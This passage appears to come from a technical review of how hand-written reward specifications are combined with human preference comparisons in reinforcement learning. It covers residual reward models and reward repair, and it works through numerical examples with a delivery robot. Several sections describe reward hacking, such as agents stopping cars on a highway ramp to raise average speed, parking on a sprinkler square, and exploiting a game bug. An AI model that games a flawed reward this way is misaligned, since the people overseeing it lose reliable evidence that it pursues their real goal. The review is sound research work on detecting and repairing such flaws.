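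Assumption 3 requires more than rankings can provide. Suppose runs can complete one, two or three task steps. A reward model that gives them totals of 1, 2 and 3 fits every ranking with a margin of at least 1, and so does a model that gives them 1, 2.9 and 3.9. A cautious policy always completes two steps, while a risky policy completes three steps 60% of the time and one step 40% of the time. The risky policy has the higher expected total under the first model (2.2 to 2), but the cautious policy has the higher expected total under the second (2.9 to 2.74). Both models have a loss of 0, so further rankings of such runs can't decide between them. The problem doesn't arise if every policy leads to one certain outcome, since the best policy is then the one whose run ranks highest.

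The assumption also covers only most of the trajectories in the sample that the program labelled, but the proof applies it to the trained agent's trajectories. Training optimises the agent for high learned reward, which may lead to behaviour that the sample never covered and that the model scores wrongly. This is how reward hacking arises in a learned reward. The proof includes such errors in ε_t but does not bound ε_t.

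This method uses no human comparisons, and the paper calls it "human-independent". People still have to write the automaton, and nothing later in training can supply what they left out. The experiments also include no human labels, so they don't measure how many human answers an automaton can replace.

### Sharing the comparisons between a formula and people

A less drastic approach is to let the program label a pair when the two scores are far apart and ask a person when they are close. With a threshold of 0.15 metres, the program would label two of the three pairs of delivery runs, since A beats B by 0.3 and C beats B by 0.2. A and C differ by only 0.1, so that pair would go to a person, who might well choose C because it gave people more room.

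However, showing people only the pairs with close scores won't reliably uncover what the formula leaves out. Suppose one robot races past people at a distance of 1.5 metres and stops 20 centimetres from the shelf, while another passes slowly at the same distance and stops at 45 centimetres. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.05. The difference of 0.25 is well above the threshold, so the program ranks the faster robot higher and no person sees the pair. To catch such cases, a designer also has to show people a random sample of the pairs whose scores differ by more than the threshold.

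No published experiment appears to have trained a single reward model on both human labels and labels from a temporal logic formula or automaton. The closest evidence comes from work with cruder rules and with AI models that label pairs.

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) uses hand-written rules to compare two answers from a language model. One rule favours the longer answer, for example, and another favours the answer with fewer offensive words. A rule gives no label if the answers tie or fall outside the range where the rule seemed to work. A statistical model combines the rules' outputs into one label with a confidence level. The combined labels matched the original labels 53 to 68% of the time, depending on the dataset.

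The researchers then trained reward models on a small set of original labels plus the rule-based labels with the highest confidence. In one dataset, where the original labels came from GPT-4, training on 2,419 original labels alone gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 61.3%. Adding 1,890 rule-based labels raised it to 63.4%, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.3%. The larger batch included labels with lower confidence, so the drop may be due to lower label quality as well as the number of labels added. The largest gain, from 71.2% to 78.2%, came from adding 16,522 rule-based labels to 989 human ones, though the test set had only 386 examples. In a large dataset of human-labelled conversations, adding rule-based labels gave no improvement once there were 7,236 original labels. Overall, the rules helped most when original labels were scarce.

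The combined rules often made the same kind of mistake. When a user asked for the year Nebraska joined the union, the rules ranked the answer "What year?" above "1867". None of the rules checks whether an answer is correct, so using them to label more pairs would only produce more of these mistakes.

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, divide the work between people and a vision-language model, a network that measures how well an image matches a sentence. The network scores each frame of a clip against a description such as "Push and close a drawer", and the program labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. The current reward model then serves as a check on the label:

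- If the reward model's prediction is close enough to the label, the program keeps it.
- If the reward model gives the label less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the program reverses it.
- The pairs in between are uncertain, and the program picks some of them at random for a person to label.

The human labels are also used to retrain part of the vision-language model, which improves the automatic labels, whereas a formula would stay the same until someone rewrote it.

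On five simulated manipulation tasks, this system did as well with 1,000 human labels as PEBBLE did with 2,000. At three to five seconds per label, that saves 50 to 83 minutes per task. When the vision-language model had already adapted to a related task, 500 labels were enough. Automatic labels alone failed, even with the filter. When the human labels were for randomly chosen pairs instead of uncertain ones, the system still did better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels, but worse than the full system. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from the extra automatic labels, and some from sending people the uncertain pairs. The paper calls the labels human but doesn't describe who gave them, so they may have come from a scripted teacher.

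*RLTHF* (2025) takes a similar approach for language models. A language model labels all the data, and a reward model trained on those labels flags the pairs whose labels are probably wrong. People correct only those pairs.

### Random slips and repeated errors

Suppose a program uses a formula to label 800 of 1,000 pairs and gets 5% of them wrong, while a person labels the other 200 and gets 10% wrong. Together they produce 40 + 20 = 60 wrong labels, compared with 100 if the person had labelled all 1,000 pairs. The person also labels only a fifth as many pairs.

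But the two kinds of error have different effects. The person's 20 errors are slips that could occur on any pair. If ten of the person's labels concern the same situation, the chance that at least half are wrong is about 1 in 600, and it falls further with more labels. The reward model will therefore almost certainly learn the right preference.

All 40 of the formula's errors occur when one robot races past a worker and the other slows down. The formula doesn't include speed, and the racing robot gets closer to the shelf before time runs out, so the program labels it as better every time. The error rate is therefore 5% overall but 100% in this situation, and the reward model learns to reward racing past people. If the program labels 8,000 pairs instead of 800, it makes 400 errors of the same kind, and the reward model assigns a higher probability to the wrong preference.

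The person's labels may not be enough to correct this. If the situation also makes up 5% of the person's pairs, it occurs in 10 of them, and the person gets 9 right. The reward model is then trained on 41 labels in favour of racing and 9 against. For the correct labels to outnumber the wrong ones, the person would have to label n such pairs, where 0.9n > 40 + 0.1n, so more than 50. If the formula supplied 8,000 labels, the person would have to label more than 500. It would be much less work to identify the situation, delete the formula's labels for it and rely on the person's.

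Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the pattern of errors matters. They reversed 10 to 40% of a scripted teacher's labels in simulated walking, running and manipulation tasks, either at random or with a probability that depended on the two trajectories being compared, such as how similar they were or how much their motor forces differed. RIME, a method that detects and filters out random label errors, did significantly worse with some of these patterns than with random errors. In most settings, methods without such a filter did better than RIME.

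Patterned errors aren't always worse than random ones. In one walking task, errors that depended on motor forces did less harm, and the difference grew with the error rate. A filter can find patterned errors if they conflict with what the reward model learns from the other labels. If every label for a situation is wrong in the same way, as in the delivery example, the reward model has no correct labels for that situation to compare them with.

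This matters for Ghosh and colleagues' system, whose filter is based on RIME. Li and colleagues found that language models' errors resemble the patterned kind, so the filter may keep some of the consistent mistakes that people need to correct.

People's errors also follow a pattern, since they make more mistakes when two clips look alike than when the clips clearly differ. A program that sends people the pairs with the closest scores may therefore give them harder questions than a random sample would, and an error rate measured on random pairs would then be too low. These errors do little harm if the two runs are about equally good, but they matter more if the difference is important and hard to see, such as a few centimetres of clearance.

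### Using symbols as hints

A description too incomplete to rank trajectories can still help a reward model learn why a person preferred one. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) proposes PRIOR, a method in which the teacher still answers every comparison. The description is a list of symbols, which are statements that are true or false in each state. The main experiment uses an 8 × 8 grid in which the agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The eight symbols indicate whether the agent is at a particular edge or in a particular corner.

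PRIOR uses the symbols to estimate which states mattered in a trajectory. One network learns to predict the last state from the earlier ones, and the weight it gives to each earlier state serves as an estimate of that state's importance. A second network learns to predict the teacher's answer from both trajectories, and the program measures how strongly each state affects the prediction. The program then adds penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss if the learned rewards don't match these estimates:

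$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda_p L_p + \lambda_{r0} L_r(\tau_0) + \lambda_{r1} L_r(\tau_1)$$

L_r is the penalty from the first network, which applies to each of the two trajectories, and L_p is the penalty from the second network. The constants λ weight the penalties. The penalties are soft constraints, because the reward model can depart from the estimates if doing so fits the teacher's answers much better.

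Verma and Metcalf report that PRIOR halves the feedback needed. In the grid, it learned a suitable reward and reached the goal after 40 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 96. A person could make the extra 56 comparisons in less than five minutes, and the labels came from a scripted teacher that never made a mistake. The task is also unusually favourable to the symbols, since one of the eight is true only at the goal. A version that computed the penalties from the raw observations instead of the symbols also reached the goal, although its rewards were less similar to the true ones. The symbols therefore can't account for all of the improvement.

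PEBBLE's difficulty seems to have come mostly from the sign of its rewards. The true reward was negative everywhere except at the goal, which gives the agent a reason to get there quickly. PEBBLE learned positive rewards, which can make wandering worthwhile. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the level of a reward, so the teacher's answers couldn't have corrected this. When Verma and Metcalf forced the rewards of both methods to be negative, both agents found the best route. PRIOR's rewards were still closer to the true ones, with a distance of 0.54 compared with 0.82 for PEBBLE's.

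## Adding a learned correction to a specified reward

PRIOR and the methods in which a program labels the comparisons train the agent on a learned reward alone. The specification can also remain part of the reward. The delivery robot would then receive the engineer's points for arriving on time, plus a second reward that a network has learned from people's comparisons.

### Choosing the weight in a fixed sum

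The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$r(s,a) = r_{spec}(s,a) + \lambda\, r_{human}(s,a)$$

The designer chooses the constant λ before training. Suppose people's comparisons have produced a learned reward for riding smoothly, and the robot could end up with one of three policies:

| Policy | Specified total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|
| Rushes to the shelf | 10 | 2 |
| Drives there smoothly | 8 | 7 |
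| Stays parked | 0 | 12 |

The smooth policy has the highest sum if λ is between 0.4 and 1.6. With a smaller λ the robot rushes, and with a larger one it stays parked, because standing still is the smoothest behavior.

The range for λ also depends on how carefully people answer. If someone picks the smoother of two clips 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of 1 between the clips' totals. A more attentive person with the same taste might pick it 88% of the time, which gives a gap of 2. Doubling all the learned totals moves the range to 0.2–0.8. A λ of 1 would then produce a smooth delivery with the first person's labels, but a robot that stays parked with the second's.

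Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used such a sum for a simulated off-road vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People answered 350 comparisons and gave reasons for their choices, such as safe clearance or a shorter path. The researchers fitted four versions of the learned reward. Two were trained to predict the reasons as well as the choices, and two penalised rewards that were large or changed abruptly between steps. The researchers normalised the specified and learned rewards and trained policies with λ at 0.1 and 0.2. Three annotators then compared the resulting trajectories without knowing which policy had produced each one.

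| Learned reward fitted to | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Annotators' approval, λ = 0.1 | Annotators' approval, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

A policy trained on the task reward alone succeeded 67.5% of the time, so a learned reward fitted only to choices brought no improvement. Doubling the learned reward's weight made the annotators like the result less without the penalty and more with it. The best weight therefore depends on how good the learned reward is, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Standard deviations reach 7 points, so the smaller differences in success rate mean little. In its main comparison, the paper reports 77.5% for the sum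 at λ = 0.2, which matches none of the four versions.

The best weight can also depend on unrelated settings. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) describes steering an already trained robot towards a requested route. A weight of 1 worked best at one step size of the steering algorithm, but the result dropped to 55.6% with steps four times as large. Task success alone was a poor guide to the weight, because with very large weights the robot succeeded again only by ignoring the requested route. *VORTEX* (2025) describes the usual search for a weight as tedious trial and error. In reinforcement learning, each trial can require a full training run, and someone has to judge the result.

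Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing one weight in advance. They first train a policy on the baseline reward, so people don't have to spend time teaching the robot the basic task. They then ask people to compare pairs of trajectories and use the answers to produce a set of Pareto-optimal policies, meaning policies that no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another. All three policies in the delivery example are Pareto-optimal. The researchers collected preferences in a user study and used them to train a robot to move among pedestrians. According to *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024), the method allows a smooth transition between the baseline objectives and people's preferences.

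Someone still has to choose from the set, but they can do so by watching robots instead of guessing a constant. In *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Marta (2025) argues for keeping several objectives because a single reward function can't capture most human goals. On the opposite view, the baseline reward is a first attempt at describing what people want and their answers should correct it, so there is no trade-off to preserve.

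### Shaping rewards that leave the goal unchanged

A specification can also serve purely as a hint about how to reach a goal that something else defines. This is called reward shaping, and in one form of it the hint can't change which policy is best. The designer writes a potential function Φ, which estimates how promising each state is, and the agent receives an extra reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

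$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. For the delivery robot, Φ could be minus the distance to the shelf in metres. With γ = 1, the robot gains 1 point for each metre it moves towards the shelf and loses 1 for each metre it moves away, so driving in a circle earns nothing. If moving away carried no deduction, the robot would gain points on every lap.

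Over a run of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the robot started, and nothing the robot does can change it. Every policy receives the same extra amount, and the policies keep their order.

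*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the same result for single decisions. Let Q(s,a) be the highest total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes it to Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, shaping doesn't change which action is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result in 1999, and it holds even if Φ is badly wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that Φ may change during training, but must be zero in every final state if runs have finite length. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from the shelf and runs out of time. If the final potential isn't set to zero, the robot earns 8 points from shaping when it stops 2 metres short and 5 when it stops 5 metres short. The shaping would then reward near misses, even if the real goal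 counts both runs as failures.

The theorem concerns the best policy, which training may never find. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) points out that the choice of network and the way the agent explores can keep it from finding that policy in a reasonable time. Adding even a constant c to the potential changes each step's reward by −(1 − γ)c, which leaves the best policy the same but affects what the agent tries first. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such shifts to speed up learning.

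Most specified rewards don't have this form. Wang and colleagues note that the rewards their language model wrote have no such guarantee. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which trajectory is best. A bonus at every step can give the agent a reason to prolong a run.

The guarantee also means that a potential can't add a requirement. If the engineer wrote the rule about keeping a metre away from people as a potential, it would have no effect on the best policy, and the agent would still have to learn the whole rule from people's comparisons. Potential-based shaping can therefore shorten the agent's training, but it doesn't reduce how much of the goal people have to define.

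### A task reward that fades out

Liu and Chen (2022), in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, separate what everyone needs from what varies between people. To shake hands, a robot always has to bring its hand to the other person's, but people differ in how firm a grip they like. The designer writes a rough reward for the common part, and the robot learns the rest from comparisons:

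$$r = \lambda_t\, r_{task} + r_{learned}, \qquad \lambda_t = \lambda_0\,\frac{T-t}{T}$$

Here t is the current training step and T is the last one. The weight falls linearly from λ₀ to zero, so the rough reward guides the robot towards useful behaviour early in training, and only the learned reward remains by the end.

Liu and Chen call this reward shaping, but it isn't potential-based. In their test, a simulated robot feeds a person with a spoon, and the rough reward at each step is minus the distance from spoon to mouth. The total over a run favours moving the spoon as fast as possible, though the person may want it to approach slowly. The fading weight is meant to remove this bias, provided the agent has enough training time left to unlearn it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, which shrinks its shaping rewards during training for the same reason.

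A scripted teacher answered 50,000 comparisons of whole trajectories. Its hidden reward included deductions for spilled food, strong forces and fast movements. The rough reward alone was of little use, but combining it with preferences brought the agent close to one trained on the true reward. The combination also did better than preferences alone, both with PEBBLE and a second learning algorithm. It still performed well when the teacher made mistakes, such as giving the wrong answer 10% of the time.

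These results come from one task, with three runs per method. Every preference-based method received the same 50,000 labels, so the experiment measures how much behaviour improves with a fixed number of labels, not how many labels the rough reward can replace. Liu and Chen also say the weight has to be tuned carefully, and they set λ₀ to 15 with PEBBLE and to 1 with the other algorithm.

### Fitting the correction to the specification's errors

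In Liu and Chen's method, the program fits the learned reward to the labels without taking the task reward into account. The labels therefore have to teach the learned reward everything, including that the spoon should reach the mouth. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues change this in *Residual Reward Models*. They define the reward as

$$r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'\bigl(s,a,r_0(s,a)\bigr)$$

where r₀ is the specified reward and r′ is the correction term, a neural network that receives the value of r₀ as one of its inputs. The program puts the whole sum into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts only r′.

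Labels change r′ most when the person disagrees with the specification. The engineer's reward for the delivery robot subtracts 4 points for squeezing slowly past a worker and 1 for racing past. While r′ is still zero, the formula predicts a 95% chance that a person prefers the racing robot. If the person chooses the slower one, the loss is about 3, and training adjusts r′ to reduce it. If they choose the racing robot, the loss is only 0.05 and r′ hardly changes.

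Cao and colleagues justify this with Bayes' rule. Let D be the set of labels. The probability of a reward function given the labels is

$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r)\,p(r)$$

The second factor expresses what the designer believed before seeing any labels. Suppose that belief is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the specified reward with standard deviation σ. Taking logarithms and writing r′ for r − r₀ gives

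$$\log p(r \mid D) = \log p(D \mid r) - \frac{(r')^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so the most probable reward minimises

$$L(D,\, r_0 + r') + \frac{(r')^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

One intermediate line in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the squared term, which would make a reward more probable the further it is from the specification. The lines after it have the correct minus sign.

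The constant σ is the designer's estimate of how far off the specification may be. Suppose A and B are one-step clips, and r₀ favours B by 1 point but a person picks A. With σ = 1, the best correction after this one label gives the two clips equal reward. After ten such labels, A leads by 1.8 points. With σ = 0.1, one label narrows B's lead by only about 0.015 points.

### The bounded correction and its scale

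The program replaces the squared penalty with a final tanh, an S-shaped function that keeps the network's output between −1 and 1. Small corrections are then not penalized, and no number of labels can push a correction beyond 1 point per step. The designer no longer has to choose σ, but the scale of the specified reward r₀ now plays a similar role. A correction of 1 is negligible if r₀ varies by hundreds of points, but it can easily outweigh r₀ if r₀ varies by hundredths.

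The paper gives two versions of the normalisation meant to prevent this. In the main text, the program subtracts the average of r₀ and divides by its standard deviation. In the appendix, it only divides, and only if the standard deviation is above 1, which according to the paper was never necessary in the reported experiments. The difference matters for small rewards. For example, if r₀ has a standard deviation of 0.05, the first version makes it vary 20 times as much, while the second leaves it unchanged. Anyone repeating the experiments would have to check which version the code uses.

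Neither version handles rare, large rewards well. Suppose the delivery robot receives 10 points for arriving and nothing on the other 599 steps of a run. The standard deviation of the reward is about 0.4, so the appendix version leaves the bonus at 10, and the version in the main text raises it to 24. The correction can change the reward on that step by only 1. Corrections could still add up to more than 10, but only if the network spread them over the run.

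Training follows PEBBLE's loop, except that the program fits only the correction to the labels and keeps r₀ fixed. In most tasks, the teacher compares 50 new pairs of 50-step segments every 5,000 steps. Cao and colleagues also leave out PEBBLE's exploration phase before the first labels. The total reward consists mostly of r₀ at the start, so the agent already moves toward useful behavior and the first segments are worth comparing.

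### Results in simulation

The main experiments cover eight tasks, with ten runs each. In four tasks, a robot arm presses a button, sweeps a puck into a hole, opens a door, or unlocks a door. In two others, a two-legged robot and a four-legged robot walk. The last two repeat the button and puck tasks with camera images instead of exact object positions. A scripted teacher gave 5,000 or 10,000 labels per run for the arm tasks and 500 or 1,000 for the walking tasks.

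Cao and colleagues tried specified rewards from three sources. The hand-written rewards for the arm use the distances from hand to object and from object to target, while those for the walking robots only penalise leaning over. GPT-5 wrote the second set from the task description and the simulator's source code, and didn't revise it after training. The third set comes from imitation learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward, so these rewards contain information that a designer wouldn't normally have.

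All three helped the agent learn faster than PEBBLE. GPT-5's rewards did best for the robot arm when the agent had exact positions, but on the walking tasks the agent learned more slowly with them than with the simple penalty for leaning. For the two-legged walker, GPT-5's reward is the sum of a speed term worth up to 1 point and two posture terms worth 0.5 each. A robot that stands still in the right posture gets about half the maximum. The speed term gives almost nothing at a standstill and only 0.14 at half the target speed, so the robot gains little from its first slow steps. The correction has to cancel some of the reward for standing before it can teach the robot to walk.

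The success rates in these experiments are averages over the middle half of the runs. This keeps one lucky run from distorting the result, but it also hides how badly the worst quarter did.

The specified rewards were not enough on their own. On the door-unlocking and button tasks, agents trained on r₀ alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents with the correction reached 100%, even when r₀ measured only the distance from hand to object and not whether the object moved. With camera images, the success rate was near 0% for the specified rewards that Cao and colleagues tested alone, because those rewards couldn't use the object's current position. Adding the correction solved both tasks.

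A more familiar approach is to keep training an existing reward model on preference labels. On the button task, this reached at most 20% success with the imitation reward, compared with 100% when the same reward stayed fixed and a separate network learned the correction. Cao and colleagues found that the reward model almost stopped changing as soon as they switched from demonstrations to preferences.

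The clearest evidence about saving labels comes from runs with less feedback. The standard schedule of 50 labels every 5,000 steps requires 5,000 labels over 500,000 steps. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% with 5 labels per update, and also when updates came only every 20,000 steps. With a hand-written or GPT-5 reward, the agent still succeeded at least 85% of the time. At three to five seconds per label, a person could give the 500 labels needed for five per update in 25 to 42 minutes, compared with four to seven hours for 5,000. The imitation reward did less well with small updates because the demonstrations covered only some of the states the agent encountered.

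### Wrong labels and wrong specifications

Cao and colleagues also tested unreliable teachers on the button task. One sampled its answers from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so most of its mistakes were on close pairs. Another reversed 10% of its answers, and a third 15%, regardless of how close the pair was.

| Teacher | Preferences only | With hand-written reward | With GPT-5 reward | With imitation reward |
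|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random on close pairs | 71.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 86.6% |
| 10% of answers reversed | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% of answers reversed | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

With 10% wrong labels, the agent was nearly certain to succeed with the hand-written reward and nearly certain to fail without it. At 15%, even the best version succeeded less than half the time. The hand-written reward encourages the agent to move towards the object regardless of the labels, but the correction still has to learn the rest from them.

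In the "preferences only" column, the first row uses PEBBLE and the other two use MRN, another preference-learning method. In a separate experiment on this task, MRN received only 100 labels. If Cao and colleagues kept that number here, a 10% error rate means about ten wrong labels, and the baseline's collapse may be due as much to scarce labels as to wrong ones. The results can't be compared with those for PEBBLE with thousands of labels.

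The researchers then replaced the specified reward with bad ones. With a reward of zero, the agent learned more slowly than PEBBLE at first because it had neither a useful specified reward nor an exploration phase. It could also learn when the specified reward was random. The researchers then reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, so that moving away from the button earned more. An agent trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful, but with the learned correction it reached 100% success.

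A reversed reward contains all the information of the original, and the correction network receives the reversed reward's value as an input, so it only has to learn that lower values are better. Within 50,000 steps, or about 500 labels, the total reward agreed with almost all of the teacher's choices. The bounds on the correction also happened to be wide enough. A correction between −1 and 1 has a range of 2, so it can reverse a reward whose values span less than that, and the hand-written rewards were on that scale. It couldn't fully reverse a reward that ranged from 0 to 5.

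On the door-unlocking task, the agent with the reversed reward also learned, but more slowly than PEBBLE, so a bad enough specification can be worse than none. A reward that is wrong everywhere is also easy to detect, because almost any comparison contradicts it. Far fewer comparisons would reveal an error that occurs only when the robot meets a worker in a narrow aisle, and Cao and colleagues didn't test a reward with that kind of error.

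### A real robot arm and human labels

Cao and colleagues trained policies for a Franka Panda robot arm in simulation and ran them on the real arm without further training. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. In the hardest task, the arm had to pick up a cube and carry it to a target, and the specified reward measured only the distance from hand to cube. The policy with the correction succeeded in 85% of trials on the real arm after 600,000 training steps and in 95% after 800,000, while PEBBLE's policies never succeeded.

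The gap was smaller on easier tasks. In cube pushing, the policy with the correction succeeded 70% of the time after 600,000 steps, compared with 50% for PEBBLE's policy. After 800,000 steps, the rates were 95% and 90%. In a task that only required the arm to reach the cube, the final rates were 100% with the correction and 95% for PEBBLE. A specified reward seems to matter most when an agent without one rarely comes across the right behaviour, because a teacher comparing two clips can give little guidance if neither shows the arm near the cube.

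People supplied the labels in only one experiment. Five volunteers compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window. They made 20 comparisons every 10,000 steps and 400 in total, which takes about half an hour at the usual pace. The specified reward was again the distance from hand to object. Over five runs, the agent with the correction learned faster than PEBBLE and reached a higher success rate. The paper shows this in learning curves but gives no final numbers.

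The volunteers saw each segment's cumulative reward above the clip. Cao and colleagues describe the number as a tiebreaker, and most volunteers went against it in some pairs, but they don't report how often the volunteers' choices agreed with it. The volunteers were also asked to avoid ties, which gave them a reason to consult the number when two clips looked equally good. Unaided people make the most mistakes on close pairs, so these labels were probably more accurate than ordinary human ones. Both methods had this advantage, so the comparison between them is still informative, but 400 labels may not be enough for people who see only the clips.

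## Repairing a specified reward that rewards the wrong behaviour

Most of the specified rewards in *Residual Reward Models* left out part of the task, and the labels supplied the rest. The engineer's reward for the delivery robot is worse because it favours racing past people, and more training on such a reward only reinforces that behaviour.

### Four plausible rewards and what agents did with them

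Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulators: highway traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards, then scored the agents with a true reward they had never received. Later work on repairing rewards uses the first three simulators and replaces the Atari game with a tomato-watering puzzle from Leike et al. (2017).

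In the traffic simulator, the agent controls self-driving cars that have to join a highway full of simulated human drivers. The goal is a short average commute, but the flawed reward measures the average speed of all cars. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone slows to 25 metres per second. If they stop on the ramp, the highway cars can drive at 30, and the average over all 22 cars is about 27. Agents with small networks learned to merge, while agents with large networks learned to stop on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed but also the average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

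In the pandemic simulator, the agent chooses among five levels of social distancing for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The flawed reward covers health and the economy but leaves out the political downsides of restrictions. The larger agents imposed strict rules early, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues point out that strict rules may cause unrest when the public sees few signs of infection.

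The insulin simulator models a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the agent chooses a dose every five minutes. Pan and colleagues used a flawed reward that measured health risk but left out the cost of treatment. In the repair experiments, the flawed reward instead measures the cost of insulin and hospital visits, and the true reward measures health risk. An agent trained on the flawed reward saves money but harms the patient's health.

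In the tomato puzzle, the agent must water nine tomatoes on a grid by visiting them. The flawed reward counts tomatoes that look watered. Stepping on a sprinkler square makes dry tomatoes look watered, so the agent goes there and stays.

Pan and colleagues found that with five of nine flawed rewards, more capable agents earned a higher flawed reward and a lower true one. With four of these five, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, so a reward that works in a trial with a small network can fail when the engineer trains a larger one. The flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so checking that they usually agree isn't enough either. Some failures come from bugs in the environment rather than from the engineer's priorities. In Riverraid, some agents earned a reward for surviving without shooting by exploiting a bug that froze their plane at the start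 of the level.

### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) propose Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Like the residual model, PBRR adds a learned correction to the specified reward, but it differs in which runs people compare and how the program fits the correction.

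PBRR also needs a reference policy, an existing and possibly mediocre way of acting. For the delivery robot, this could be the slow, hand-coded controller that the warehouse used before. The method repeats these steps:

1. The program trains an agent on the specified reward plus the current correction, which is zero in the first round.
2. It records k runs of this agent and k runs of the reference policy.
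3. A person compares each of the agent's runs with each of the reference policy's runs, which gives k² labels.
4. The program separates the labels that agree with the original specified reward from those that contradict it.
5. It fits a new correction to all the labels collected so far.

Once the delivery robot has learned to race, it races in every run, so comparing two of its runs reveals little about whether racing is good. Comparing a racing run with one by the slow controller reveals much more.

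### A loss that prefers to lower rewards

The correction g has to fit the labels, but the program also penalises it for changing rewards that seem to be right:

$$L(g) = L_{pref} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(W)^2$$

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss, computed on the sum of the specified reward and the correction. D⁺ contains the pairs of runs that the specified reward ranks as the person does, and D⁻ contains the other pairs. A and B are the two runs in a pair, W is the run the person preferred, and g of a run is the total correction over its steps. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties.

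The paper prints the preference loss without its minus sign. Minimising that version would produce a reward that contradicts the labels, so anyone implementing the method has to put the minus sign back.

Suppose the specified reward gives a racing run 10 points and a run by the slow controller 6, and a person prefers the slow run. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this answer a 1.8% chance, so the cross-entropy loss is 4.0. A correction that lowers the racing run to 5 points or raises the slow run to 11 would put the slow run 1 point ahead and reduce the loss to 0.31.

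The last term of the loss penalises corrections to the preferred run but not to the rejected one. With λ₂ = 0.5 and no other contradicted pairs, raising the slow run's reward by 5 points adds a penalty of 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, while lowering the racing run's reward by 5 points adds nothing. The program therefore lowers the reward for racing instead of raising the reward for the slow run.

Raising the reward for the preferred run would be risky, because the person may not like everything in it. If the slow controller takes a pointless detour, for example, a higher reward for its whole run would encourage the agent to copy the detour. This happened in the tomato puzzle when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed both penalties. Their reference policy watered only three tomatoes. The correction raised the reward for what that policy did, so the agent copied it and didn't explore the part of the grid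 with the other tomatoes.

The penalties suit specified rewards that are too high for some behaviour. Their weight falls as labels accumulate, in case the specified reward has other faults. The researchers set both constants to 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺. This is undefined if the specified reward disagrees with every label, because D⁺ is then empty, and the researchers don't say what the program does in that case.

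### When one label is enough and when none will help

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use small abstract examples to show when the method works and when it fails. A version with the delivery robot could have four routes to the shelf, with the reference policy always taking the outer lane:

| Route | Specified reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow aisle at high speed | 10 | 1 |
| Main corridor | 8 | 9 |
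| Outer lane | 6 | 4 |
| Loading bay | 3 | 2 |

The agent first takes the narrow aisle. A person compares this with the outer lane and prefers the outer lane, so the program lowers the reward for the aisle to below 6. The main corridor now has the highest reward, and it is also the best route. One label was enough because the specified reward was wrong about only one route that mattered. If the program picked pairs at random from 100 routes, it would need 50 labels on average before a pair included the narrow aisle.

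Now suppose the loading bay has a true value of 12. After the first label, the robot takes the main corridor, and the person prefers this to the outer lane. The specified reward already ranks the two routes this way, so the correction doesn't change. The robot keeps taking the main corridor and never tries the loading bay, and more labels of the same kind won't alter this.

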